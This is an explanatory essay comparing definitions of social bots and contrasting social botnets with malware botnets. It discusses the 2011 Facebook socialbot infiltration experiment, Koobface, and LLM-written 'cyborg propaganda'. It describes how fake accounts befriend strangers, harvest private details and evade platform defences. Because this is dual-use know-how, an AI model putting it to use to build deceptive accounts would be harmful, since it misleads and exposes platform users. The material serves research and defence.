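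The confusion arises partly because two research communities adopted almost the same word. Gorwa and Guilbeault trace "socialbot", one word, to information security. The first conference paper on socialbots, in 2011, described automated accounts that take on an invented identity, infiltrate real people's networks and spread malicious links or advertisements. Security researchers treat such an account as an adversary and often call it a sybil. "Social bot", two words, is a looser term that social scientists mostly use, and it covers many kinds of automation on social media, hostile or not.

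The attacks that the security researchers studied depended on imitation. On Facebook, a stranger usually had to become someone's friend to see their private details. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2015) describes a large infiltration experiment there, in which more than 20 per cent of real users accepted friend requests indiscriminately and more than 60 per cent accepted them from accounts with at least one contact in common. On Twitter, anyone could follow and address strangers, so an operator could do a great deal without passing for a person.

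### Definitions that mention imitation

The most cited definition comes from Ferrara and colleagues, who define a social bot as an algorithm that "automatically produces content and interacts with humans on social media", while "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior". They were worried about software that people can't recognise as software. Some of the bots they describe fill in a profile with material from the web, post at the times of day a person would, or copy a particular user's habits, and these all fit well with the part of the definition about emulating people.

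"The Rise of Social Bots", by Ferrara and colleagues, defines social bots as trying to emulate human behavior, but some of its own examples don't fit. It counts simple news feeds and automatic customer-service replies as benign social bots, and a news feed doesn't emulate anyone. It also cites a study of a botnet that tweeted about the Syrian civil war as a sign that some advanced social bots "may no longer aim at mimicking human behavior". If emulation were required, those accounts would not be social bots. Ferrara and colleagues probably meant to describe the typical case, but the definition doesn't make this clear.

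Later writers have kept different parts of the definition by Ferrara and colleagues. Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, calls a social bot an account that software controls "predominantly or completely". He credits this to the earlier article, whose definition mentions emulation but not predominant control. The survey's main text still describes bots as trying to mimic a human user "more or less faithfully". *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2026) begins with software "mimicking human behavior" but then lists news aggregation among the benign uses. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) cites the same article and keeps automatic content and interaction, but leaves out emulation. So citing Ferrara and colleagues doesn't show whether an author thinks a social bot has to imitate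 people.

Stieglitz and colleagues do require imitation. They reviewed 103 papers on social media bots and sorted the kinds of bot they found by intent (malicious, neutral or benign) and by imitation of human behaviour (high or "low to none"). They count only bots with high imitation as social bots because, in their view, "social" should refer to pretending to be someone a person could interact with, and not merely to the kind of website the bot runs on. By this definition, a program that posts the same advertisement a hundred times is a spam bot but not a social bot, and a program that posts earthquake warnings isn't a social bot either.

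The grid separates harmfulness from human-likeness, because a bot can have either without the other. Of the 103 papers, 52 used the word "malicious" for bots or their behaviour and only 20 used "benign", so a reader of this literature could easily conclude that social bots are hostile by nature.

The imitation dimension combines writing like a person with claiming to be one. Humorous bots, which compose jokes, are in the high row because they write much as people do, although many of them state in their profiles that they are bots. Sybils are in the same row because they claim to be people, and of the two, only sybils deceive anyone. The high row also includes social botnets in political conflicts, with the Syrian study as the reference, although Abokhodair and colleagues had concluded that their network made no effort to mimic human behaviour. If researchers can't agree on how human-like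 one of the best-documented cases was, imitation will be hard to judge for an unfamiliar account.

### Definitions that rest on automation

Grimme, Preuss and colleagues (2017), in *Social Bots*, thought the definition by Ferrara and colleagues slightly too narrow. They use "social bot" as an umbrella term for "(semi-) automatic agents" that pursue a purpose "by means of one- or many-sided communication in online media". Under this definition, a social bot must communicate, but it need not imitate a person. Chat bots, spam bots and political bots all qualify. Programs that correct typing errors on Wikipedia don't, because they edit content without communicating. Nor do programs that play an online game in someone's place, even though these imitate a human player. Abokhodair and colleagues, in contrast, had counted the computer-run characters in World of Warcraft as social bots.

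Grimme and colleagues included partly automated accounts in their definition for a practical reason. With the German television station Pro7, they set up 30 fake Twitter profiles. Software decided when each account paused as if asleep, when it posted and whom it followed, but people wrote the posts, because generating creative text automatically would have taken far more effort than building the rest of the system. (Language models have since removed most of that effort.) After eight days the accounts had about 1,350 followers, some of whom were disappointed or angry to learn that the profiles were fake. A definition that required software to write the posts would have excluded all 30 accounts.

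This definition is too broad. It includes Siri, Apple's phone assistant, and ELIZA, a 1960s program that played a psychotherapist, neither of which has a social media account. Grimme and colleagues accept that discussing social bots' influence on society requires more precise terms.

Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, define bots as social media accounts that are "totally or partially automated". They argue that automation is an objective criterion, whereas intent, the capacity to imitate people and the type of activity are more subjective. Whether an account posts by script is a matter of fact, but reasonable people may disagree about whether it seems human or means harm. They wrote this during a dispute over detection tools. Critics had labelled some accounts that automatically post news headlines as human, then counted it as an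 error when the tools classified them as bots.

The word "partially" is a problem because it sets no minimum amount of automation. Read literally, it would count a person who schedules one birthday greeting as a bot. Cresci and colleagues sensibly recommend scoring accounts by their degree of automation instead of sorting them into bots and humans, but anyone who wants to count or remove bots still has to pick a cut-off.

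Lopez-Joya, Diaz-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring social bots*, use a definition that tries to set the threshold by what the automation achieves. A social media bot is an account "automated enough to produce content and/or interact with other accounts". This doesn't settle whether a tool that publishes a greeting its user wrote is automated enough. The tool has arguably not produced any content, but it has published a post that other people see and answer.

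Automation is also harder to check than the word "objective" suggests. A platform can look at how an account logs in and which software it uses, but outsiders have to infer automation from the posts, as they did in the Syrian case. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, cautiously calls what it finds "automation-consistent behavior". One of the measures it draws on is the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts,

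$$CV = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the average gap and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gaps. A feed that posts exactly once an hour scores 0, and posts at random moments score about 1. Low scores suggest a schedule. However, a script that posts at 8:15, 12:30 and 19:00 every day has gaps of 4.25, 6.5 and 13.25 hours, which gives a score of 0.48. It never deviates by a second, yet on this measure it falls about halfway between a clock and chance. An operator who adds random delays can push the score higher still.

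### A definition from first principles, and 200 million accounts

*What is a Social Media Bot?* (Ng and Carley, 2025) collects 18 definitions from academic papers published between 2016 and 2024. Nearly all mention automation or software in some form, but only five mention imitating or impersonating people. Ng and Carley complain that existing definitions often assume malice, although the same technology can spread propaganda or public health notices.

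Their alternative starts from the users, content and relationships that make up a social media platform. They define a bot as an automated account that performs "a series of mechanics" on a platform, including creating, distributing, collecting and processing content, and forming or dissolving relationships. A bot need not do all of them. A fake follower only forms relationships, and a news aggregator mostly distributes content. Imitation is optional, since a bot could be "built to mimic humans" or to do something else well.

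This describes more clearly what bots do, but it does little to settle which accounts count as bots. It again gives no threshold for "automated". Because it mentions collecting content, it also covers scrapers, programs that download posts in bulk and may never address anyone.

Ng and Carley then compared bots with humans in Twitter data from 2018 to 2021, about 5 billion tweets by some 200 million users. The data covered seven events: elections in Asia, Canada and the United States, the coronavirus pandemic, the ReOpen America campaign, and the films *Black Panther* and *Captain Marvel*. A machine-learning program called BotHunter estimated the probability that each account was a bot, and they counted accounts scoring above 0.7 as bots. Across the events, bots made up 21.9 per cent of users on average. The highest share was 43 per cent, in the US election data.

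Bots posted and retweeted more often and used more hashtags and mentions, while people posted more pictures and videos and were more likely to reply to or quote others. In their profiles, 27.0 per cent of humans and 21.4 per cent of bots gave an identity, such as "fan" or "son", and the bots kept more closely to subjects that matched their stated identity. Among accounts with a family identity, family words made up 19 per cent of the bots' content on average and 4 per cent of the humans'. Both groups interacted mostly with humans, who made up about 90 per cent of a bot's contacts and 93 per cent of a person's. A smaller comparison with Telegram, a messaging platform, found similar differences in language.

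Ng and Carley also report that bots communicate in a star pattern, in which many accounts surround a core, while people's contacts branch out like a tree. This finding rests on diagrams that show only the most frequent communicators in the Asian election data, so the evidence for it is weaker than the averages. The paper is inconsistent about sentiment, since its abstract links positive words to bots and its results link them to humans.

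These results don't really test the definition, because the bots were accounts that BotHunter classified as bots. BotHunter takes the regularity of posting into account, so some of the differences in activity may reflect how it classifies accounts. Its classifications also can't show how well bots imitate people. Ng and Carley conclude that bots "have not entirely mimicked humans, yet", but a bot that mimicked a person perfectly would have scored below 0.7 and counted as human. BotHunter doesn't match their definition either. In their list of definitions, the 2018 paper introducing BotHunter describes bots as "malicious automated agents", the kind of definition they wanted to replace. Cresci and colleagues warn against much the same mismatch, judging a detector by a definition other than the one it uses.

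### Three questions and six accounts

Gorwa and Guilbeault doubt that a single definition is enough, so they ask separately about structure, function and use. The structural question covers whether a bot posts through the platform's programming interface or by simulating clicks in a browser, whether a person steps in, and whether any software is involved at all, since one published experiment used "bots" that the experimenter ran by hand. The functional question is what the system can do, including whether it converses or only broadcasts, and whether it identifies itself as a bot or impersonates a person. The ethical question is how people use it and how that affects others.

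The three disputed criteria correspond fairly well to these questions. Automation concerns structure, imitation concerns function, and intent concerns use. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to define "bot" by structure, function, or use.

Six accounts show where the definitions diverge:

- A weather feed posts a forecast every hour, and its profile says that it is automated.
- A news agency's account posts each headline automatically, and an editor occasionally steps in.
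- A covert persona has an invented name and face, and software posts and replies to strangers in its name.
- A cyborg account belongs to a real activist who writes some posts and has a script repost allies overnight.
- A paid troll sits in an office and types political comments under a false name.
- A hijacked account belongs to a real person, but a stranger has the password and runs a script that posts links to a scam.

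| Account | Ferrara and colleagues | Stieglitz and colleagues | Grimme and colleagues | Cresci and colleagues | Ng and Carley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather feed | Yes by their examples, no by their wording | No, a bot but not a social one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| News agency's auto-poster | Yes by their examples, no by their wording | No, a bot but not a social one | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Covert persona | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
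| Cyborg account | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Treated as a cyborg |
| Paid troll | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hijacked account run by a script | Depends on imitation | Depends on imitation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These verdicts apply the definitions as written, and a few are debatable. For example, Grimme and colleagues exclude "curator bots" that collect content and present it to readers, and a news agency's auto-poster is similar.

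The covert persona is the only account that is a social bot under all five definitions, and the paid troll is the only one that is a social bot under none. Yet both may deceive a reader in the same way, by posing as someone who doesn't exist. The definitions that mention imitation apply it only to software, so it narrows the set of automated accounts and never adds a human-run one. All five definitions are therefore too narrow for anyone who mainly cares about false identities.

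Hijacked accounts are also hard to classify. A security definition by Boshmaf and colleagues, quoted by Stieglitz and colleagues, includes software that controls a "hijacked account". Such software hardly needs to imitate anyone, because the account's friends already know the person whose name is on it. The owner may also still be able to log in. If she posts holiday photographs and the script posts scam links, the account is partially automated, like the activist's. The phrase "totally or partially automated" covers both accounts, even though only the activist agreed to the automation.

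### Cyborgs and sockpuppets

The standard description of a cyborg is a "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot", from a 2010 paper by Chu and colleagues. Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that nobody has established how much software turns a person into a cyborg, or how much human attention turns a bot into one. They ask whether people who schedule posts with TweetDeck, a common tool for managing Twitter accounts, are cyborgs, and whether a broadcaster such as the BBC runs a bot or a cyborg when it posts automatically with occasional oversight. Classifying accounts became harder still in the 2017 British general election, when some users volunteered their real profiles for political automation.

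Ng, Robertson and Carley (2024) tried to settle the question by measurement in *Cyborgs for strategic communication on social media*. They gave accounts a daily BotHunter score and looked for those that repeatedly crossed the 0.70 threshold between human and bot. They defined a cyborg as an account that changes label at least three times, with a large average change in score, which excludes small fluctuations around the threshold. Among accounts present in every month of the data, 15.85 per cent were cyborgs in a coronavirus dataset and 21.36 per cent in one on the 2020 US elections. Many belonged to public figures and activists who mixed automated posts with their own.

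Those percentages are weak evidence of how common cyborgs are. Ng and colleagues set their thresholds at the 75th percentile, so the method would produce a result roughly like this, somewhat below a quarter, whatever the accounts were doing. The accounts present throughout also made up less than 4 per cent of all users in either dataset and were presumably among the most active. A person who posts a few photographs one day and fifty retweets the next might change label without using any software.

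Sockpuppets are the opposite case, false identities that people run by hand. The best-known operation was that of the Internet Research Agency near St Petersburg, which reportedly employed hundreds of people to post under fabricated profiles. British and American journalists called its accounts "Russian trolls" and "Russian bots" interchangeably, and in Polish the two words are close to synonyms for manipulation of any kind. Gorwa and Guilbeault suggest calling automated accounts social bots and keeping "sockpuppet" for those run by people. This rule is useful but doesn't settle how to classify cyborgs.

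In some newer operations, software writes the messages and real people post them. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call this cyborg propaganda. An organiser sends an instruction through an app, a language model writes a different version of the message for each supporter in their own style, and the supporters post the results from their own verified accounts. Part of the evidence is the companies' promotional material, which shows what they advertise but not necessarily what works. Journalists have also found that one such platform, LogiVote, has clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

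None of these accounts is automated, and each belongs to the person it names. The software imitates its own user. Kunst and colleagues argue that the audience is deceived about where the opinion came from and how independent it is, not about whether the poster is human. None of the definitions in the table was designed to cover this kind of deception. The definition by Grimme and colleagues might just include it as semi-automatic communication, if the app and its users together count as the agent.

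### What each criterion is good for

Imitation is the criterion to use in studying deception. To find out whether bots create a false impression of popular support, a researcher has to know whether readers take the accounts for people, so a labelled weather feed is irrelevant. The weakness of this criterion is that whether an account passes for a person depends on who is looking. Ng (2025), in a summary of the 200-million-account study, writes that most social media users can point out bot-like accounts, but the study cites an experiment in which security students did about as well as random guessing.

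It would help to separate how human an account seems from whether it claims to be a person. The claim is often easy to check because it appears in the name, photograph and profile text. Under this distinction, the humorous bots would be openly automated accounts that write well, and the covert persona would be deceptive even if its posts were clumsy. The criterion would still miss harm that doesn't require deception, such as flooding a hashtag.

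Defining social bots by automation alone suits measurement and questions about scale. Software lets one operator run a hundred accounts around the clock, which is worth knowing whether or not the accounts fool anyone. This definition also keeps helpful bots in the data, so researchers can compare them with harmful ones. Ferrara argues that automation can be defined without judging motives, whereas calling something spam often requires judging the intent of the person behind it. However, a count of automated accounts can include ones that are neither deceptive nor harmful, and people who quote such counts rarely make that distinction.

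Intent matters most to anyone deciding what to punish or remove. People object to an influence campaign because of what its organisers are trying to do, and would object nearly as much if the organisers did it by hand. But outsiders can seldom observe intent, and bots designed to be useful can also do harm. Ferrara and colleagues give the example of the false accusations that spread widely on Twitter after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013. They report that this was mostly due to bots that retweeted posts automatically without checking them.

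## What does a network of social bots share with a botnet, and where does the likeness stop?

People who use social bots to influence others usually run dozens or thousands together, and researchers call such a group a "botnet", a word borrowed from computer security. A 2011 experiment on Facebook is a good test of how well the word fits, because the researchers copied the design of a malware botnet without infecting any machines.

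### A botnet made of Facebook profiles

In *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues describe how they built and ran the network at the University of British Columbia. They adapted the design of a botnet whose machines take orders over the web, replacing the infected machines with fake profiles. They chose Facebook because they expected it to be a difficult target. People there mostly connected with friends and family, and an automatic defence, the Facebook Immune System, checked every action on the site.

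The research team, as operator, gave orders to a control program it called the "botmaster", although many security writers use that word for the person in charge. The program sent commands over a command channel to 102 social bots, each consisting of a profile and the software that ran it. The bots sent everything they collected back through the same channel.

Each bot could read something on a profile, write something, make a connection or break one, and every command combined these operations. Each bot had one built-in command, which occasionally posted a random quotation as a status update. The control program sent the rest, such as orders to befriend a contact's friends or copy whatever a contact's profile showed. The team ran all 102 bots and the control program on one computer of its own and put no software on other people's machines, though an operator could have spread the bots and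 the control program over many computers.

The experiment lasted eight weeks and had three phases. During setup, the first phase, the team created 49 male and 53 female profiles by hand, though the design also allowed software to create them. The control program then connected the bots to one another so that no profile started without friends.

In the second phase, bootstrapping, the bots sent friend requests to 5,053 randomly chosen users. Of these, 976 (19.3 per cent) accepted, most within three days. Users accepted 22.3 per cent of requests from female profiles and 15.9 per cent of those from male ones. People who already had many friends were more likely to accept.

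The third phase, propagation, took six weeks. The bots looked up the friends of the people who had accepted their requests, then sent requests to 3,517 of those friends. This time 54.6 per cent accepted, and the rate rose to about 80 per cent among people who had many friends in common with the bot. Sociologists call this triadic closure, the tendency of two people with a mutual friend to become friends themselves. The bots also received friend requests from 331 users.

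The bots sent 8,570 requests in total, and 3,055 people accepted. The bots could then read much more about these people, and sometimes about their friends, who had not accepted a request. The table shows the percentage of profiles on which each detail was visible before and after the experiment.

| Detail | New contacts, before | New contacts, after | Contacts' friends, before | Contacts' friends, after |
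|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 2.4 | 71.8 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Birth date | 3.5 | 72.4 | 4.5 | 53.8 |
| Phone number | 0.9 | 21.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Postal address | 0.9 | 19.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The percentage changes in the last two columns are small for everything except birth dates, but they apply to 1,085,785 of these friends. An increase of 1.5 percentage points in visible email addresses exposed the addresses of roughly 16,000 of them, compared with about 2,100 of the bots' own contacts. So most of the people whose email addresses the bots newly exposed had never dealt with a bot.

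Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 profiles, all after users had flagged them as spam. The team saw no sign that the Facebook Immune System had detected an organised campaign.

### How far to trust the numbers

These results describe Facebook in the spring of 2011. They don't show how many people would accept a stranger's request today, or how many fake profiles a platform would now catch.

The published totals don't quite add up. Boshmaf and colleagues give 976 acceptances in the second phase and 1,921 in the third, which makes 2,897, not the published total of 3,055. The Register's *Army of 'socialbots' steal gigabytes of Facebook user data* (2011), written before the team presented its paper at a conference, gives 2,079 acceptances for the third phase, or 59 per cent, which does produce 3,055. The team probably revised the third-phase figure and forgot to update the total. With either figure,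 friends of friends accepted about three times as often as strangers.

Press coverage made the experiment sound more successful than it was. BBC's *Socialbots used by researchers to 'steal' Facebook data* reports an estimate that a real attack could succeed 80 per cent of the time, but that rate applies only to people who already shared many friends with the bot. The success rate across all requests was 36 per cent. The article also reports 46,500 "stolen" email addresses, but by the percentages in the table, about 28,000 were visible before the bots befriended anyone.

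Facebook told The Register that the bots did unrealistically well because their traffic came from a trusted university address. It also said its records showed its defences doing better than the researchers claimed, but it gave no figure. The trusted address might explain why the automatic defences missed so many profiles, though criminals can also rent connections in ordinary homes, such as those through the infected routers described in the Justice Department's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service*. But it can't explain why people accepted the friend requests, because users don't see the sender's internet address.

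Facebook also called the research unethical. The university's behavioural research ethics board had approved the experiment, and the team encrypted and anonymised the data and deleted it after the analysis. But the people who accepted the requests did not know they were part of a study. Graham Cluley of the security company Sophos pointed out that Facebook's terms forbade fake profiles and collecting users' information without their consent.

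### The social bot as an adversary

Boshmaf and colleagues studied social bots as security researchers do, by imagining an opponent who wants something from the platform and working out what the defences would miss. Facebook's engineers reasoned the same way in a 2011 paper on the Immune System, which Boshmaf and colleagues reproduce in their slides. The engineers describe two ways to attack the network of users, taking over existing accounts or adding fake ones.

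The engineers were much less worried about fake accounts. They thought such accounts could not spread things far, because the accounts had few trusted connections and no history. In a short article for *Socialbots*, a collection by Hwang, Pearce and Nanis, Boshmaf's team explain that the defences of the time blocked hijacked accounts, which usually belonged to real people and had been taken over by spam bots. The team suspected Facebook didn't regard fake accounts as a real threat. The experiment suggests that this was a mistake, since the average bot made 30 connections with real people in eight weeks.

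Defences against sybils relied on the same assumption. Some proposals for file-sharing networks would check members against a social network such as Facebook. A member with many links in the file-sharing network but few friends among genuine Facebook users would look like a sybil. This only works if sybils can't easily make friends with real people, and the experiment showed that they can.

Boshmaf later designed a defence, Íntegro, that doesn't rely on this assumption. *Security analysis of malicious socialbots on the web* describes how it first estimates which real users are likely to befriend fake accounts, then gives their friendships less weight when it ranks accounts by how trustworthy they look. In a trial at Tuenti, Spain's largest social network at the time, Íntegro let the company detect at least ten times as many fake accounts as its existing system did. The main argument for this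 way of thinking is that a model of the attacker's behaviour led to a better detector.

The definitions tend to assume malicious intent, which is a drawback. *The Rise of Social Botnets* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) defines social bots as software-controlled accounts that "mimic human users with malicious intentions", and a social botnet as a group of these accounts that cooperate in malicious behaviour under a single botmaster. Read strictly, this would exclude the 102 bots on Facebook, because Boshmaf's team wanted to improve the platform's security, even though users who received friend requests from them could not have told them from malicious bots.

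*Growing Bot Security* (2016) also objects that in this kind of research "agency lies solely in the hands of defense coders and cybercriminals". Ordinary users appear only as victims. The Facebook experiment supports the criticism, since users did almost everything that mattered in it. They accepted requests from strangers, sent requests of their own, and flagged the only 20 profiles that Facebook blocked. The researchers did recognise the importance of users. *Key Challenges in Defending Against Malicious Socialbots* (Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, 2012) lists making security usable for ordinary people as one of three difficulties for defenders, along with controlling automation on the web and tying online identities to offline ones.

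### Property by property

Like a malware botnet, the Facebook network had an operator, a control program, a command channel and many units that carried out commands. The two differ mostly in their units, which are automated accounts in the Facebook network and infected machines in a botnet.

| Property | Malware botnet | Social botnet |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | An infected machine | An account that software runs |
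| How control is gained | Malware gets onto the machine without its owner's informed consent | The operator usually registers or buys accounts |
| Who is wronged | Owners of the machines, and the targets of attacks | People whom the accounts deceive, spy on or drown out, and the platform; sometimes nobody |
| What limits size | The supply of vulnerable machines and the speed at which owners clean them | The platform's checks, the price of accounts and the money they bring in |
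| Where the evidence lies | On infected machines and in network traffic | In patterns across accounts and in the platform's records |
| Who can act | Owners, internet providers, security companies, and police with legal authority | Mainly the platform |
| What remains after a shutdown | Malware on the machines until someone removes it | The operator's software and any data it copied, and other users' reposts |

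An infected machine is useful for its hardware and internet connection, while a social bot's account is useful for its name, its history and its place in other people's lists of friends. Size therefore means something different for each kind of network. A thousand infected machines have roughly a thousand internet connections between them, but a thousand social bots may share one. Foster, who ran the security company ZeroFOX, considers social bots poorly suited to the flooding attacks for which malware botnets are famous, because the whole group can be run from one computer (*The Rise Of Social Media Botnets*, 2015).

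A botnet operator gains control of a machine by breaking in or by tricking its owner. The operator of a social botnet can register accounts instead, as Boshmaf and colleagues did. They contrast their network with Koobface, a botnet that spread through hijacked profiles, and note that an operator who wants to hijack profiles must first infect a large number of machines. Foster describes another method, in which the operator offers an app and people link their accounts to it. The Islamic State's "Dawn of Glad Tidings" app worked this way, posting through all its users' accounts at once. Those users had real names and friends, and they had chosen to install the app. A hijacked account, however, resembles an infected machine, because its owner has lost control of it to a stranger.

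Both kinds of network can harm people outside them. The Justice Department (2026) reports that the operators of KimWolf, JackSkid and other botnets it acted against sold access to infected devices to other criminals, and that some targets of the resulting attacks lost tens of thousands of dollars. But a malware botnet also wrongs the owner of every machine in it, even if it never attacks anyone, because a stranger is using the owner's property. Accounts that an operator registers have no other owner, so a network of them wrongs people only through what it does. The Facebook bots misled the 3,055 people who accepted their friend requests and exposed the details of those people's friends, while a group of labelled weather bots that share one control program wrongs nobody.

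Malware such as Sality can spread by itself, so a malware botnet can grow until it runs out of vulnerable machines or until owners clean infected machines faster than it infects new ones. KimWolf and JackSkid raised that limit by infecting devices that earlier operators could not reach because a firewall would normally shield them from the rest of the internet.

Social bots don't spread in this sense. The people who befriended the Facebook bots did not become bots, and after eight weeks the network had 82 working profiles, fewer than it started with, although its reach had grown. To enlarge the network, an operator must obtain more accounts and get them past the platform's checks, which costs money. In *Design and analysis of a social botnet*, a longer version of the study, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues (2013) conclude that an infiltration campaign might make a profit but was not particularly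 attractive as an independent business.

Boshmaf's team found social bots on sale in 2011 for up to $29 each. Some years later, *#TrollTracker*, a guide from DFRLab, a group that investigates disinformation, put the income from 1,000 bots that each follow ten customers a day at about $33 a day. At $29 a bot, it would take nearly two and a half years to recover the cost. People who sell followers must therefore use far cheaper accounts, and an operator who pays for convincing ones presumably expects something more valuable, such as political influence or data for fraud.

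The best evidence of a malware botnet is the malicious program itself, which an investigator can find on an infected machine's disk. Counting the infected machines is difficult, as it was with Torpig, but an investigator can establish whether a particular machine is infected. Social bots leave nothing on other people's computers, so anyone without the platform's records has to look for them by comparing accounts.

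DFRLab lists six signs that accounts belong to one botnet: the same pattern of speech, identical posts, similar usernames, similar creation dates, identical activity and a shared location. It looks for at least three before drawing a conclusion. Before an election in Malaysia, DFRLab found 22,000 accounts that each used two anti-opposition hashtags and tagged 13 to 16 real users. In a campaign against a cartoon contest in the Netherlands, the individual accounts were too new to look suspicious, but dozens posted identical tweets. Facebook's defences seem to have missed the 2011 network partly because they checked profiles one at a time.

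These signs are better evidence of coordination than of automation. Volunteers who paste the same slogan on the same afternoon would show several of them. DFRLab also holds that an account can't be a bot if it writes individual posts and replies to people, but this was already false in 2011. In the collection by Hwang and colleagues, two members of a winning team describe how their bot, "James M. Titus", competed for the attention of 500 Twitter users in February of that year. It answered people with stock phrases such as "right on baby!" a couple of hours after they wrote, and some conversations lasted half a dozen exchanges. In two weeks, 107 of the target users followed it.

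A social botnet usually exists on one company's service, so that company can act alone and at once. Twitter suspended the Syrian network without needing the police or a court. Shutting down a malware botnet takes far more people, because the machines belong to thousands of owners in many countries. For the operation against Sality, the Justice Department (2026) thanks police units in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, as well as Europol and Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors. Kapko reports that Europol traces the work back to 2017. When the Justice Department neutralised the American part of a network of home and office routers that Russian military intelligence had compromised, it had a court's authorisation, because the routers belonged to people who had done nothing wrong.

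Only the platform can remove the accounts in a social botnet. Anyone else who finds them can block or report them. More people can act against a botnet of infected machines, since an internet provider can see suspicious traffic and warn its customer, and the owner of a machine can wipe it.

### Why a suspended account is gone and an infected machine is not

An account exists only as records on the platform's computers, so the platform can remove a bot from the network by suspending its account. Once the platform stops accepting the login, the account can't post, reply or read anything closed to the public, even if the operator still has the software that ran it.

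A malicious program, by contrast, is on the disk of someone else's machine. Seizing the control server cuts off the operator's orders but leaves the program on the disk. The program may keep looking for a new server, as Torpig did with its changing list of domains, or carry on with work it has already received. The weakness that let it in may also remain.

CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* describes cleaning as a separate stage from the disruption, in which Shadowserver works with internet providers to find the infected machines and notify the people affected. Sometimes the authorities do the cleaning too. In November 2026 they removed a malicious program named Gootloader from more than 100 servers and also seized web domains, according to Phillips (2026), in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*. Cleaning 100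 servers is manageable, but few investigators could do the same for three million devices in people's homes.

However, suspending accounts and seizing a control server are not quite comparable, because they hit different parts of the two networks. The counterpart of seizing a control server would have been confiscating the Canadian team's computer halfway through the experiment. The bots would have gone quiet, but their profiles would still have existed, with their friends and their access to those friends' details, and anyone with the passwords could have restarted them. Seizing a control server leaves the infected machines intact in much the same way. In practice, a platform can reach every unit of a social botnet, while no single organisation can do this for a malware botnet.

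Suspending social bots also doesn't undo everything they did. Foster describes "martyr bots", accounts that publish a malicious link and get banned, while the reposts by thousands of other accounts stay up. Suspension also can't retrieve data that the operator has already copied, and copying data was the purpose of the Facebook experiment. The team's copies no longer exist, but a criminal would have kept them. Most importantly, the operator keeps the software and can register new accounts. A malware operator who loses a botnet has to infect machines again, which is usually harder, though that depends on how well the platform guards against mass registration.

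### What the shared vocabulary is good for

Calling a group of social bots a botnet draws attention to the operator. Ten thousand accounts that seem to praise a politician independently may all be expressing one operator's opinion. The term also suggests useful things to look for, such as how orders reach the accounts, whether the accounts act together, and what happens to the rest if the platform removes some. In the Facebook network, the 86 per cent of bots that made no more than 50 connections each accounted for 70 per cent of all connections, so removing the few most successful profiles would have had little effect.

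Foster reports that operators sell social botnets outright or rent them for a limited time, much as the operators of KimWolf and JackSkid sold access to infected devices.

*The Art of Social Bots* (2019) describes a botnet as a group of bots that someone manages and programs "to act in an organized manner". This neutral definition is enough here because it covers Torpig, the 102 Facebook profiles and Eggdrop's linked chat-room bots. Confusingly, the paper then uses "social botnet" for a botnet that receives its commands through a social network, which could consist of infected machines.

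Unlike the neutral definition, *Political Propagation of Social Botnets* (2022) emphasizes how social botnets differ from networks of compromised machines. It calls the two "very different" and traces the key differences to command, control and communication. The Facebook experiment suggests otherwise, because its command structure came from a web-based malware botnet, and Boshmaf and colleagues argue that an operator could even send the commands over an existing malware botnet. The two kinds of network are most alike in command and control. The paper is more convincing when it adds that social botnets need a set of invented identities, since an infected machine needs none.

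### Where the vocabulary misleads

Security terms can suggest an infection where there isn't one. The BBC said that a socialbot "takes over control of a social networking profile", which sounds like a break-in, but the researchers had made every profile themselves. *A sneak into the Devil's Colony* (2017), a review of research on fake profiles, mentions "infected users" alongside normal users and bots when describing how a network of social bots works. Accepting a bot's friend request does not infect the user's computer. A user who thinks it does might run an antivirus scan, which would find nothing, when they should remove the contact and check who can see their birth date.

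The word "botnet" also implies crime. *A sneak into the Devil's Colony* defines a botnet by its control channel, which issues commands "to perform unlawful activities". That fits Torpig, but many coordinated bots do nothing unlawful. The contest that James M. Titus won involved teams of supporting bots, and the players took part for fun, though they deceived the people they targeted. Hwang and colleagues imagine groups of bots that reconnect feuding communities, encourage people to vote or answer false rumours with well-sourced facts. Some of these ideas seem naive, but if we define every botnet as criminal, we judge the bots before looking at what they do.

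Finally, "botnet" suggests that each unit has an owner who doesn't know what is going on. This is true of infected machines, and it is why the team that took over Torpig was so careful. A fake profile has no such owner, so deleting one harms only the operator, unless the platform has mistaken a real person's account for a fake. If Twitter had suspended the 15 peripheral accounts in the Syrian study as part of the botnet, real people would probably have lost their accounts, even though no malware had touched their computers.

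## Can infected machines and social bots be part of one operation?

Several operations have combined infected machines with social bots. Cases differ in what the operator broke into (computers, accounts or both) and what the operator automated (accounts, web browsing or only the forwarding of other people's traffic). Other operations use social media without any social bots, or use infected machines to imitate people outside social media.

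### Koobface: infected computers that ran fake accounts

Koobface, a malware botnet that appeared in late 2008, spread among users of Facebook and Twitter. Users received a link that seemed to come from a friend. It led to a fake YouTube or Facebook page that asked them to install an update to Flash, a program for playing video. The "update" was the malware, and the infected computer then helped find more victims.

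*The Koobface Botnet and the Rise of Social Malware*, by Thomas and Nicol, describes how each infected machine regularly checked a control server for tasks. One task was to register a Facebook account, using a randomly generated profile with a photo, a birthday and interests, and to join groups about things like Harry Potter. Another was to log in to an existing fake account, send friend requests to random members and accept any that arrived. A researcher at the security company Trend Micro, quoted in eWeek's *Koobface Worm Poses as Facebook User*, wrote that the software "behaves like a regular Internet user". It checked whether an account had reached its limit on friend requests, to avoid alerting Facebook. Once an account had friends, an infected machine sent them malicious links.

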